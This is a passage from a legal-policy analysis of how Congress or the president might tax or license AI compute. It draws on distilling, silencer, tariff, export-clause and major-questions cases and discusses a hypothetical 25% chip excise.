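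The U.S. Department of Justice argues that Jones was wrong to focus on hobbyists who give up distilling because of the ban. By that measure, it says, an ordinary registration requirement would fail too, since some distillers would rather quit than register. It argues that the court should ask instead whether people who obey the rule become easier to tax, and that they do, because they distill where inspectors can reach them. The department adds that *Dewitt* concerned a ban on an untaxed product, and that the Supreme Court at the time contrasted that ban with liquor rules, which apply to the taxed product itself.

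The challengers dispute the history as well as the logic. Andrew Grossman leads both cases, and the fullest version of the argument is in the *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that his firm and The Buckeye Institute, an Ohio think tank, filed for Ream. According to the petition, the 280-page House report of 1867 mainly described large commercial distillers who bribed officials. The tax was then $2 a gallon, more than the spirits sold for. Two inspectors testified that they had never found an illegal still in a home. A Massachusetts representative proposed the ban without explanation, at a time when the temperance movement was strong in that state.

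The government cites other testimony about a still in a house cellar, and an 1866 Treasury report of many small stills in city garrets and cellars. This evidence shows that home stills existed, but not how much revenue the government lost to them. The Court will not need that figure if it defers to Congress, but may want it if it follows Jones.

Much depends on how the justices describe home distilling. If it is just one way of distilling, the ban only restricts where taxpayers work, much as other rules specify which locks they must use. If it is a separate activity, the ban abolishes something Congress claims to be taxing. The second description is closer to what happens in practice, because most hobbyists cannot rent an industrial building to make five gallons of whiskey. But the first fits the older cases better, and the Court may well reverse the Fifth Circuit for that reason.

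The commerce power will probably play little part. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Supplemental Brief in Ream v. U.S. Department of Treasury* (2026) still defended the ban under that power in January, but the government has since dropped the argument in both cases. Ream still wanted the Supreme Court to consider it and overrule *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), which let Congress ban homegrown marijuana for personal use. His *Reply Brief* (2026) argues that the government can't avoid *Raich* by dropping the commerce argument, because its tax argument relies on the same deferential reading of "necessary". The Court could tighten that standard in *McNutt* without mentioning commerce, and a stricter standard would affect rules attached to any federal tax.

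### Silencers and a tax of $0

The home-distilling ban at least protects a tax that people still pay. On August 5, 2026, a federal trial judge in Texas decided *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*, a case about firearms rules that Congress had left in place after removing the related tax.

The National Firearms Act of 1934 put a $200 tax on making or transferring certain weapons, and the Supreme Court upheld the act as a tax measure in *Sonzinsky*. A buyer must send fingerprints, a photograph and a description of the weapon to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), then wait for approval. ATF keeps a central registry, and violations carry up to ten years in prison. In July 2025 Congress cut the tax to $0, starting in January 2026, for silencers, short-barreled rifles, short-barreled shotguns and a miscellaneous group of weapons. It kept the $200 tax on machine guns and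 on destructive devices such as grenades. Gun owners, manufacturers and gun-rights groups sued on the day the president signed the law, and fifteen states joined them.

Judge James Wesley Hendrix of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas held that the registration and approval rules for the four untaxed classes had lost their constitutional basis. Because a tax must raise some revenue, rules that help collect a $0 tax cannot rest on the taxing power.

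The government had three fallback arguments. The first was that Congress had kept a separate annual tax of $500 or $1,000 on businesses that import, make or deal in these weapons. Hendrix answered that the business tax has its own registration rule, which nobody had challenged. Congress wrote the disputed rules to help collect the $200 taxes.

The government then argued that the registry was a necessary and proper way to enforce the business tax. For example, if one person transfers many silencers, the records may reveal an unregistered dealer. ATF's figures gave this argument little support. Businesses already subject to the tax made between 87.5% and 98.5% of the weapons in each class from 2016 to 2020, so the registry could expose an untaxed maker in only a small share of cases. In 2025 ATF rejected 691 applications over problems with the business tax, equal to 0.03% of the year's roughly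 2.2 million transfers of all weapons under the act, which Hendrix thought was far too little.

I's a weaker statistic than it looks.

Applicants who know that ATF checks for unpaid tax will usually pay before they apply, so an effective rule produces few rejections. Hendrix's stronger point was that if a $1 annual tax on grocers could justify fingerprinting everyone who buys broccoli, almost any activity would be open to federal regulation.

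The last argument was that Congress could have passed the same rules under the commerce power. Hendrix did not deny that it could, but he held that Congress had not used that power in 1934 and that a court may not uphold a law under a power Congress never invoked.

### Can an unnamed power save a law?

Hendrix conceded that Congress does not have to name the power it is using, a rule Roberts had repeated in *NFIB*. Roberts was quoting *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), in which the Supreme Court upheld a rent control law under the war power. But Hendrix read the rule as still requiring that a judge be able to tell from the statute which power Congress used. The firearms act is in the tax code and refers to taxes throughout. Two sections mention imports or interstate commerce, but nobody had challenged those, and Hendrix took them as proof that Congress knew how to invoke the commerce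 power when it wanted to.

*NFIB* is hard to reconcile with this, because the Supreme Court upheld the insurance payment as a tax even though Congress had called it a penalty and had written findings about interstate commerce into the act. Hendrix replied that the Court had first examined the text and structure. But the same kind of examination would help the government in the silencer case, because rules on who may buy a manufactured weapon, and when the seller may hand it over, closely resemble a regulation of commerce.

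His other main authority, *Florida Prepaid v. College Savings Bank* (1999), is also not closely related to the case. It concerned whether Congress had validly exposed states to patent lawsuits. The Supreme Court requires unusual clarity before it lets Congress override a state's immunity, and a company's sale of a silencer to a customer raises no comparable concern.

Hendrix's own appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had also written in *United States v. Ardoin* (1994) that the firearms act could rest on either the taxing power or the commerce power. He treated the remark as unnecessary to that decision, inconsistent with earlier ones and out of date after *Lopez*. But *Lopez* concerned the mere possession of a gun near a school, so it casts doubt on federal rules for a hobbyist who makes a silencer in a garage and keeps it, but not on rules for a factory that ships silencers from Utah to Texas.

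That difference matters because the plaintiffs attacked the rules in all their applications, which normally requires them to show that no application is valid. Hendrix could strike down the rules for interstate sales only by refusing to consider the commerce power at all. That refusal is the part of the ruling most likely to fail on review. His holding that a $0 tax cannot support a registry looks much more likely to survive.

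The injunction protects only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers, and Hendrix delayed it for seven days so the government could seek relief from a higher court. Appeals from his court go to the Fifth Circuit, where *McNutt* is binding unless the Supreme Court reverses it. Similar suits were pending in Missouri and Kentucky when he ruled. A judge in Kentucky has to follow *Ream*, which is more favorable to the government, although *Ream* also involved a tax that still raised money.

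### Three additions to the chip excise

Suppose Congress passes the specimen excise with three additional rules. Manufacturers and importers must enter every accelerator in a federal registry, with its serial number and first buyer. Owners must report each chip's location every three months. And nobody may operate an "untaxed training cluster", a large group of linked accelerators on which no one has paid the excise. Assume for now that Congress relied only on the taxing power.

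| Rule | Under *McNutt* | Under *Ream* | If the rate falls to $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of newly made or imported chips | Very likely valid | Very likely valid | Loses its basis for new chips |
| Location reports long after the sale | Doubtful | Likely valid with evidence of evasion | Loses its basis for new chips |
| Ban on using chips whose owner still owes tax | Probably valid | Very likely valid | Has no new debts to enforce |
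| Ban on clusters of chips that never owed tax | Invalid | Probably invalid | Invalid |

The registry is the easiest to defend. The IRS could compare serial numbers with tax payments to see which chips had not been taxed. If a factory registered 100,000 chips at $30,000 each and paid $600 million, the agency would know that the factory still owed $150 million. Jones accepted this kind of record-keeping for distillers. The registry also doesn't stop anyone from making, buying or using a chip.

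Location reports have a weaker connection to the tax. A company owes the excise only once, so the chip's location three years later does not change the bill. The government would have to show that the reports help it find chips that escaped the tax at the start. They could help with exports, for example. The Constitution forbids a tax on exports, so sellers will ship some chips tax-free, and location reports could reveal that a chip supposedly in Canada was running in Ohio. That would justify reports on chips sold for export much more easily than reports on every chip in the country.

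Evidence of evasion would matter here, and a new tax would have little of it, whereas Congress banned home stills after decades of liquor-tax fraud. Congress could start with the registry and a requirement to report exports, then add wider location reports if the IRS found that many chips had gone missing. It could also hold hearings on how companies might hide chips. A judge following *Ream* would probably accept a reasonable prediction, but Kethledge stressed that his own decision rested on facts and not speculation.

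The cluster ban's validity depends on what "untaxed" means. If the word covers only chips whose owners still owe the excise, an owner with 30,000 of them can pay $225 million and switch the cluster on. The ban then helps collect the tax and leaves the owner the choice that *NFIB* requires. Congress would be wise to write "chips on which tax remains due," because no tax will ever be due on some chips.

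If the act forbids the use of chips on which no one paid the tax, a company that bought 10,000 accelerators before the tax began could comply only by replacing them with taxed chips. The government could argue that this raises revenue, but the Court rejected the same argument about lamp oil in *Dewitt*. Even on the government's reading, *Dewitt* prevents Congress from banning an untaxed product to increase sales of a taxed one. A ban on all large clusters, including those whose owners had paid the tax in full, would be just as hard to defend because it would limit computing power without raising any revenue.

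A Supreme Court decision upholding the home-distilling ban might therefore let Congress confine accelerators to buildings that inspectors can enter, if officials showed that companies were hiding them elsewhere. But it would not let Congress use a chip tax as a general power to decide who may train AI models.

### When a later Congress sets the rate to zero

In the Senate, opponents of a bill can usually block it unless sixty senators vote to end debate. Budget reconciliation is an exception that lets a simple majority pass certain tax and spending bills. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a reconciliation bill may not include provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their policy purpose. A change in a tax rate easily satisfies this rule, but the repeal of a registry usually does not.

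In 2025 Republicans tried to use reconciliation to take silencers out of the firearms act altogether, but the Senate parliamentarian advised that this would break the Byrd rule. They cut the tax on silencers to $0 instead, which left the registration rules in place. The plaintiffs then asked a court to strike down those rules.

A later majority could treat the chip excise the same way. At a million chips a year, cutting the rate from 25% to zero would cost the Treasury $7.5 billion a year, which the majority would have to fit within its budget targets. Once the cut took effect, chip makers could argue that the registry and location reports no longer supported any tax. The government could reply that some companies still owed tax on older chips. That might justify keeping the records for those chips for a few years, but it would not justify registering new ones.

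The case would be harder if the rate were cut almost to zero. At $1 a chip, the excise would raise $1 million on a million chips, which is enough to count as revenue, but the registry might cost far more than that to run. Hendrix's grocer example involved this kind of token tax, and a judge who shared his view would probably strike the registry down. The registry would have a better chance under *Felsenheld*, since a rule can be reasonable even when the tax it protects is small.

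Congress can avoid most of this by also using the commerce power from the start. A sentence naming both powers would answer Hendrix's main objection, but writing the registry to make sense without the tax would be safer. Congress could put the registry in a separate part of the act, give it its own purpose, such as knowing where large amounts of computing power are, and apply it to chips that have crossed a state or national border. It could also add a clause keeping the registry in force if the tax ends or a court strikes the tax down. The Gun Control Act of 1968 is a useful model because Congress tied it to interstate commerce, and cutting the firearms tax to $0 did not affect it.

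Accelerators are easy to regulate on this basis because companies buy them for business, usually across state or national borders. Even if the Supreme Court overruled *Raich*, it would be protecting people who grow or make something at home for their own use, and a data center with 30,000 chips is a very different case. The commerce power could also support location reports for old chips and a limit on large clusters, but a limit on clusters would have much the same effect as the specimen license and would face the same First Amendment objection.

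The drawback of this drafting is that a registry with its own purpose would probably violate the Byrd rule, so it would need sixty votes in the Senate. A party with a bare majority might be able to pass only the tax and the records requirements needed to collect it. But the sixty-vote rule would also protect a registry once Congress had passed it, because a later bare majority could repeal the tax but not the registry.

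The specimen license, unlike the excise, has the same protection. A simple majority can set a tax rate to zero in a reconciliation bill, while repealing the license would ordinarily take sixty votes. A hostile majority could still cut the licensing agency's funding. The 2025 act that cut the silencer tax also nearly halved the ceiling on funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opponents had failed for years to abolish. If Congress did the same to a licensing agency and left the license requirement in force, developers would still need approval for runs above 10^26 operations, with fewer officials to grant it.

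## The 15% and 25% levies on Nvidia chips: taxes imposed by the president

President Trump has put two charges on AI chips without a new act of Congress, whereas Congress would set the rate of the specimen excise. The first charge was a share of Nvidia's sales to China, and the second was an import tariff. The tariff has the same 25% rate as the specimen excise, but it relies on a 1962 statute and exempts most chips that stay in the United States. Challengers can argue that no statute authorized either charge and that the tariff is really a tax on exports, which even Congress may not impose.

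### From a share of sales to an import tariff

An American company needs a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell advanced AI chips to China. In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia would get licenses for its H20 chip if it paid the government 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. In December he extended the arrangement to the more powerful H200 at 25%, with similar terms for the chipmakers AMD and Intel. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026), by a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, describes these events and makes the fullest case against both charges.

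On January 14, 2026, Trump turned the 25% charge into an import tariff. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips for Chinese buyers now have to pass through the United States for independent testing, and the tariff applies when they arrive. Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. The proclamation, printed in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), cites a Commerce Department finding that the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs.

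The proclamation identifies dependence on foreign chips as the threat but exempts most of the imports that create that dependence. The tariff doesn't apply to chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry or the public sector. The commerce secretary can exempt any other use that strengthens the American supply chain. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a client alert from the law firm White & Case, describes the result as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

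The data center exemption covers only sites above 100 megawatts, so a smaller commercial data center may have to pay the tariff. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, asks the government to drop that limit. Some chips for foreign buyers may escape the tariff. Reason describes a January deal under which Taiwanese companies building American chip plants may import 2.5 times their planned capacity duty-free during construction.

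### The data center exemption

The exemption matters far more than the tariff. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026 with almost no duty paid. A 25% charge on all of them would have come to $35.8 billion. The duty actually forgone would be lower, since the tariff covers only chips within certain ranges of speed and memory bandwidth, and products containing them.

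Trump may still remove the exemption. The proclamation told the commerce secretary to report on the data center chip market by July 1, but Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, found in late August that the department had not published the report. That month, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* covered a report that the exemption might end. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing and others should expect tariffs (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). The exemption was still under review on October 23, when CCIA also warned of separate tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair foreign trade practices.

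CCIA estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would add 15.6% to the cost of building a data center, which implies that this equipment makes up about five-eighths of the total. It also estimates that the tariff would put about $900 billion of planned investment at risk from 2027 to 2031. The investment estimate deserves more caution than the cost estimate because it depends on how companies would respond and CCIA is lobbying for a wider exemption. But a tariff without the exemption would affect American AI companies much as the specimen excise would, at least while they import most of their accelerators.

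### Why the power to regulate imports is not a power to tax them

A month after the chip proclamation, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a much larger set of tariffs. In 2025 Trump had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) to put duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods, at least 10% on goods from every trading partner, and at one point 145% on most Chinese goods. IEEPA lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that those words do not authorize tariffs.

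Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, because it raises revenue, and that the Constitution gives the whole taxing power to Congress. The government conceded that presidents have no peacetime tariff power of their own, so its case depended on the word "regulate" in IEEPA, which Roberts thought did not include a power to tax. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do, such as investigate, block and prohibit, but does not mention duties. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. It admitted that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate stock trading but cannot tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, so the government's reading would have let presidents tax exports, which the Constitution forbids.

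Justice Kagan added that the statute's nine verbs and eleven objects combine into 99 possible powers, and that none of the other 98 raises money.

Any AI agency would face the same limit. If Congress told the agency to "regulate" large training runs and said nothing about taxes, the agency could not charge developers $2 for every 10^18 operations to discourage such runs. Congress would have to grant a separate power to tax in clear words.

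All six justices in the majority accepted that reading of "regulate", but they split evenly over the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett thought the doctrine applied with special force because taxation is central to Congress's role. They pointed out that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years and that the government valued related trade agreements at up to $15 trillion. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson found the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the statute gave the same answer. Jackson also relied on committee reports, which described a power to control or freeze foreign property.

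Even the three justices who used the doctrine disagreed about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that Congress must speak clearly before it gives away a major power. Barrett sees it as part of reading a statute in context and will accept less obvious clues. The difference could decide a case about an AI statute that grants a broad power without stating it quite explicitly.

Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports, along with quotas and embargoes. An appeals court had upheld President Nixon's 10% tariff of 1971 under an earlier statute, and Congress then reused the same words in IEEPA. Kavanaugh also thought it made little sense that a president could block all imports from China but not charge $1 on them.

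That result is odd as policy, but it follows from how the Constitution divides power. A tariff, unlike an embargo, gives the president revenue that Congress never voted for. A president may therefore have stronger legal authority to ban imports of AI accelerators than to tax them.

Kavanaugh expected the ruling to have a limited effect because other statutes do authorize tariffs, and said the president had "checked the wrong statutory box". The ruling left open whether the government had to repay the tariffs it had already collected.

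### Section 232 as a basis for a chip tariff

Kavanaugh named five alternatives. The table sets their main conditions beside the kind of tariff that a president might want to put on accelerators.

| Statute | Required finding | Limit on the duty | Use for a chip tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | Serious balance-of-payments deficits | 15%, for 150 days | Poor, because it is meant for imports in general |
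| Section 201, Trade Act of 1974 | Imports seriously injure or threaten an American industry | 50%, with reductions after a year | Possible if American chip plants were losing sales |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | Unfair foreign practices burden American commerce | No fixed percentage | Possible against particular countries |
| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | A country disadvantages American commerce | 50% | Possible against particular countries |
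| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | Imports threaten national security | None | Best suited |

Section 232 is a much stronger legal basis for import charges than IEEPA. All nine justices in *Learning Resources* joined opinions that read Section 232 as allowing such charges. The clause granting this power doesn't use the word "tariff", but it lets the president take whatever action he considers necessary to adjust imports, and an earlier subsection mentions duties. The Commerce Department must also investigate first, as it did for chips.

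The main precedent is *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976). President Ford had put an extra fee on imported oil, starting at $1 a barrel, to make the country less dependent on it. Several states and utilities argued that Section 232 allowed only quotas. The Court unanimously disagreed, since a fee can reduce imports as well as a quota can. Lower courts have since read the statute generously. In 2021, a federal appeals court let Trump double the tariff on Turkish steel after the statute's original deadline for action had passed.

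But the Court called its *Algonquin* holding limited and warned that an action with only a remote effect on imports might fall outside the statute. In 1980, President Carter put a fee on imported crude oil but arranged for refiners to pass the cost on to all gasoline, including gasoline from American crude. A federal trial judge in Washington struck down the program, which was designed to make Americans drive less, because its effect on imports was too indirect.

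The January chip tariff has a similar weakness. American data centers above 100 megawatts do not pay it, so it gives them no reason to buy fewer foreign chips. It applies mainly to chips that enter the United States only because the government requires them to stop there on the way to China. Dong argues that such a charge does not really adjust imports. The government can answer that Section 232 lets a president act in stages, and that the proclamation describes this tariff as the first of two phases. The second would bring broader tariffs, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production. A court might accept that argument, but it gets weaker the longer the government goes without starting the second phase.

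If Trump removed the data center exemption, the tariff would cost American AI companies more but would be easier to defend in court, because it would discourage the imports that the Commerce Department called a threat. Exempting companies that build plants in the United States would serve the same purpose.

A president who wanted to slow AI would have more trouble using a Section 232 tariff. Section 232 addresses threats from imports, but a chip made in Arizona can train the same model as one made in Taiwan, and the tariff would not apply to it. Over time the tariff would also encourage companies to build chip plants in the United States, which might leave the country with more computing power. The next president could also end the tariff without Congress, while ending the specimen excise would take an act of Congress.

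### Letting the president or the Treasury set the rate

A fixed 25% tax on chips may be too low in two years, or too high if demand collapses, so Congress might want to let someone adjust it. The nondelegation doctrine allows this as long as the act gives an "intelligible principle," a phrase from a tariff case, *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had let the president raise or lower duties by up to half to equalize production costs at home and abroad. After an investigation, President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from 4 to 6 cents a pound. An importer sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had chosen the policy and left the president to find the facts.

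In *Algonquin*, the Court accepted far less guidance. Section 232 sets no maximum rate and no formula, but the Court found it sufficient that the statute limits the president to what is necessary to stop imports from threatening national security.

Unlike those two cases, which concerned imports, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) involved a domestic charge. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to make telephone companies support affordable service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Every quarter the commission sets the percentage of certain revenues that the companies must pay. This rate had risen above 36% by 2025. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that a law raising revenue must set a numerical rate or cap. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Kagan reasoned that a numerical cap could be meaninglessly high, and that the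 statute already limited the charge to what was sufficient for the services it described.

The Court applies no stricter delegation test to taxes than to other laws. Suppose Congress let the Treasury adjust the chip excise each year between 10% and 40%, choosing the lowest rate expected to keep growth in American computing capacity below a stated figure. The tax on a $30,000 chip could then range from $3,000 to $12,000. This law would very likely survive because it has a goal, a floor and a ceiling. A rate set to cover the cost of a defined AI safety program would also be close to the facts of *Consumers' Research*. An act that let the president choose any rate he thought appropriate would be much riskier, because it would contain no standard for judging when a rate was too high.

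A flexible excise would be more vulnerable in court on domestic chips than on imported ones. Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented in *Consumers' Research*. In his *Learning Resources* dissent, Thomas wrote that Congress may freely delegate the power to impose import duties, which he considers a matter of foreign trade, but may not delegate the power to impose internal taxes at all. Under his view, the flexible rate in the example would be valid for a chip from Taiwan but invalid for one from Arizona. Gorsuch criticized Thomas's treatment of tariffs and would limit their delegation too. The three *Consumers' Research* dissenters would need at least two more votes to overturn a flexible chip tax, and Congress can avoid the risk by setting the rate itself.

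### The ban on taxing exports

The Export Clause bars taxes on articles exported "from any State", however clearly the tax is drafted. Southern delegates at the Constitutional Convention had feared that a northern majority would tax their tobacco and rice. The modern Court still applies the ban strictly, even to taxes that do not single out exports.

*United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1996) concerned a general 4% federal tax on certain insurance premiums paid to foreign insurers. IBM had insured goods that it was shipping abroad, and it sought a refund of the tax. The Court had ruled in *Thames & Mersey* (1915) that taxing the insurance on an export shipment amounts to taxing the export. The government did not dispute that the two taxes were alike, but argued that the Constitution should allow a tax that applies equally to exports and other goods. The Court rejected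 this argument because the Export Clause makes no exception for such taxes.

Two years later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, the Court considered when a charge on exports is a payment for a service rather than a tax. Shippers paid 0.125% of the value of their cargo toward harbor maintenance, or $1,250 on $1 million of shoes. Congress meant the charge as a user fee, but the Court unanimously struck it down for exports because the value of cargo is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbor. A charge based on the size of the ship and its time in port would have been easier to defend. In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), the Court had allowed a flat charge of 25 cents for a stamp on each package of tobacco for export. The stamp helped prevent fraud, and its price did not depend on how much tobacco the package held or what it was worth.

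BIS could therefore probably have charged each exporter the actual cost of testing its chips, if a statute allowed it. But the Nvidia levies rise with sales. At 15%, a license for 1,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $4.5 million, and one for 10,000 would cost $45 million, although BIS might do almost the same work for both.

### The case against the Nvidia levies

The 15% charge has the simplest legal problem because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars BIS from charging a fee in connection with an export license application. Dong argues that a share of the licensed sales is plainly such a fee. The government could call the charge a voluntary bargain, but the ban would mean little if BIS could collect from any applicant who agreed to pay. If the charge were not treated as a fee, the government would have to defend it as a tax. That defense is very unlikely to succeed under *Learning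 Resources* because no statute gave the president power to impose the charge.

The Export Clause is a weaker argument against the 15% charge. H20 chips went to China from Taiwan, so it is hard to argue that they were exported "from any State". Dong acknowledges this and notes that the Supreme Court has never squarely decided the point.

The statutory objections are harder to win against the H200 levy, because the government no longer collects a fee at the licensing office and Trump can cite a tariff statute. But the Export Clause argument is stronger, because the chips now leave from American soil. Dong relies on *Thames & Mersey* to argue that courts must look at what a tax does in practice, and this one applies to chips because they are leaving the country.

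The government's best reply is that import duties have always applied to some goods that are later exported. In 1789 the first Congress taxed imports and refunded most of the duty when a merchant re-exported the goods within a year, but it generally kept 1%. Many of its members had helped write or ratify the Constitution, and they evidently did not think the Export Clause entitled merchants to a full refund. Congress still grants these refunds, known as drawback, as a statutory benefit. On this view, a duty becomes payable when a chip enters the country, regardless of what happens to it afterward. The January proclamation denies drawback for the chip tariff.

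That history supports an ordinary tariff better than it supports this one. Suppose companies import 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, 90,000 for large American data centers and 10,000 for China. An ordinary 25% tariff without drawback would apply to every chip and collect $750 million, while the January tariff would apply only to the chips for China and collect $75 million. A chip's destination determines whether it is taxed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the government is taxing an import regardless of where it goes next.

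The government could argue that the tariff is not confined to exports, because small data centers also have to pay it. After *IBM*, though, a tax on exports does not become valid because it also falls on some domestic goods. A court would still have to decide whether the tariff taxes the export or the earlier import, and no Supreme Court decision settles that for goods that the government itself sends through the country. The challengers probably have the better argument, but they are far from certain to win. A judge who wanted to avoid a new constitutional question could instead rule that Section 232 does not cover the tariff.

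### Who could sue

A challenger would need standing, meaning a concrete injury that the levy caused and that a court can remedy. Nvidia, AMD and Intel qualify most easily because they pay the charges, but they also have the least reason to sue, since they might lose their licenses. Their Chinese customers also have little reason to sue, because they would probably rather pay extra than go without the chips.

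Dong therefore identifies many other potential plaintiffs. Cloud companies rent computing power to Chinese firms that may now buy their own chips. American AI companies compete with those firms. Buyers elsewhere may wait longer or pay more for chips if Nvidia's manufacturer gives some of its limited capacity to Chinese orders. Rival chip sellers in China lose business too.

The export license harms most of these plaintiffs, but the illegal part is the payment. If a court struck down only the payment, Nvidia could keep selling to China, and the plaintiffs would be no better off, or even slightly worse off. Dong answers that Trump's statements suggest he would not have granted the licenses without the money, so a ruling against the payment would put the licenses in doubt. That is plausible, but a judge who accepted it would have to predict what the president would do next.

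A state government may be a better plaintiff because the payment harms it directly. Most states tax a share of a company's net income based on the share of its sales made in the state. If Nvidia bore $1 billion in levies, a state with a 9% tax rate and a tenth of the company's sales would lose about $9 million. Nvidia has said it may be unable to pass the 15% charge on to customers, which helps the state show its loss. The state could ask the court to end the levy and leave the licenses in place, and it would not have to prove chip shortages or harm to competition.

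### Three chips under the specimen excise

The arguments about presidential authority would not apply to the specimen excise, because Congress would impose it. It would still have to comply with the Export Clause, so the tax on a $30,000 accelerator would depend partly on where the chip goes and when the tax becomes due.

In the first example, a manufacturer makes a chip in Arizona and sells it to a data center in Ohio. The manufacturer owes $7,500. Neither the manufacturer nor the buyer has a defense under the delegation cases or the Export Clause, because Congress set the rate and the chip is not exported. Because the specimen act taxes making, selling and importing, it should also limit the tax to once per chip.

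Suppose the maker sells an identical chip to a data center in Canada. A tax on that sale would be unconstitutional. In *A.G. Spalding & Bros. v. Edwards* (1923), the Court barred a tax on baseballs and bats that Spalding had sold for a Venezuelan buyer and delivered to the ship, because the sale was a step in the export. If the tax instead applies to every chip as it leaves the production line, the $7,500 is probably valid. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Court allowed such a tax on cheese with added fats, even though the manufacturer had made the cheese to fill foreign orders. Every maker of that cheese owed the tax, wherever the cheese went.

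Congress can therefore choose whether to exempt exported chips from an excise. Its existing excises on manufacturers generally exempt goods sold for export, and a chip excise with the same exemption would face less litigation. But the exemption would make the tax less effective at slowing AI. A company could buy 30,000 American chips for a cluster in Canada and pay $225 million less than for the same cluster in Ohio. Taxing every American-made chip at the factory would remove that advantage, but the company could still avoid the tax by buying chips in Taiwan and shipping them directly to Canada.

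The last chip arrives from Taiwan and sits in an American warehouse for three months before its owner ships it to Japan. The owner owes $7,500 on arrival, as every importer does. Since the tax does not depend on where the chip goes, the 1789 law is good evidence that Congress need not refund it. Congress would probably offer a refund anyway, so that American distributors did not lose foreign customers. The owner would then get the $7,500 back by proving that the chip had left the country.

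## Licensing AI under existing statutes: the 2023 reporting rule and the 2026 export controls

Congress has never required a license to train or release an AI model. Presidents Biden and Trump both wanted some control over the most advanced models and relied on older statutes to get it, Biden on one from 1950 and Trump on one from 2018. The usual objection to such measures is that the major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress, but courts did not end any of them. Biden's ended because Trump replaced him, and Trump's restrictions on two Anthropic models ended after 18 days of negotiation.

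### What makes a question major

The Supreme Court explained the doctrine most fully in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pollution from existing power plants to what they could achieve with the "best system of emission reduction". For decades EPA took this to mean equipment and methods that make each plant run more cleanly. In 2015 the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan read "system" more broadly, to include shifting electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. No existing coal plant could meet the new limits just by running more cleanly, so its owner would have to cut production, invest in cleaner plants or buy emission allowances. EPA expected coal's share of American electricity to fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030.

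Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that the act did not authorize the plan. He doubted EPA's reading for several reasons. EPA had found a sweeping power in an old, rarely used, gap-filling provision. That power would have changed the agency's job from making plants cleaner to deciding how much coal the country should burn, and by the same logic EPA could have closed every coal plant. Congress had repeatedly rejected a trading scheme for carbon emissions. EPA had also admitted that forecasting trends in electricity transmission and storage took expertise it did not traditionally need.

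Once a court decides that a question is major, a plausible reading of the statute is no longer enough. Roberts accepted that the word "system" could describe a shift between energy sources, but he thought it far too vague to show that Congress had handed over such a decision. He relied on earlier cases in which the Court had rejected attempts to regulate tobacco as a drug, halt evictions nationwide as a disease control measure, and make 84 million people get vaccinated or tested under a workplace safety law, even though the statute's words arguably covered the action in each case.

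Justice Kagan dissented, joined by Breyer and Sotomayor. She argued that a broad word is not the same as a vague one, and that Congress chooses broad words so that agencies can respond to problems it cannot foresee. She thought ordinary interpretation explained the earlier cases, because in each one an agency had acted outside its expertise and in a way that clashed with the rest of its statute. She saw neither problem in an environmental agency limiting pollution from power plants. In her view, the majority had invented a two-step test in which judges first decide whether a policy is too important and only then look seriously at the text.

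Kagan's objection has some force for AI, since a Congress writing in 1950 or even 2018 could not have described today's models. But her approach would not save every AI measure, because a judge who followed it would still ask whether the agency knew the subject and whether the rule fit the statute.

### Biden's reporting rule

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order that made companies report to the Commerce Department on any training run above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the specimen license. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the cluster had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 chips that could each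 reach 10^15.

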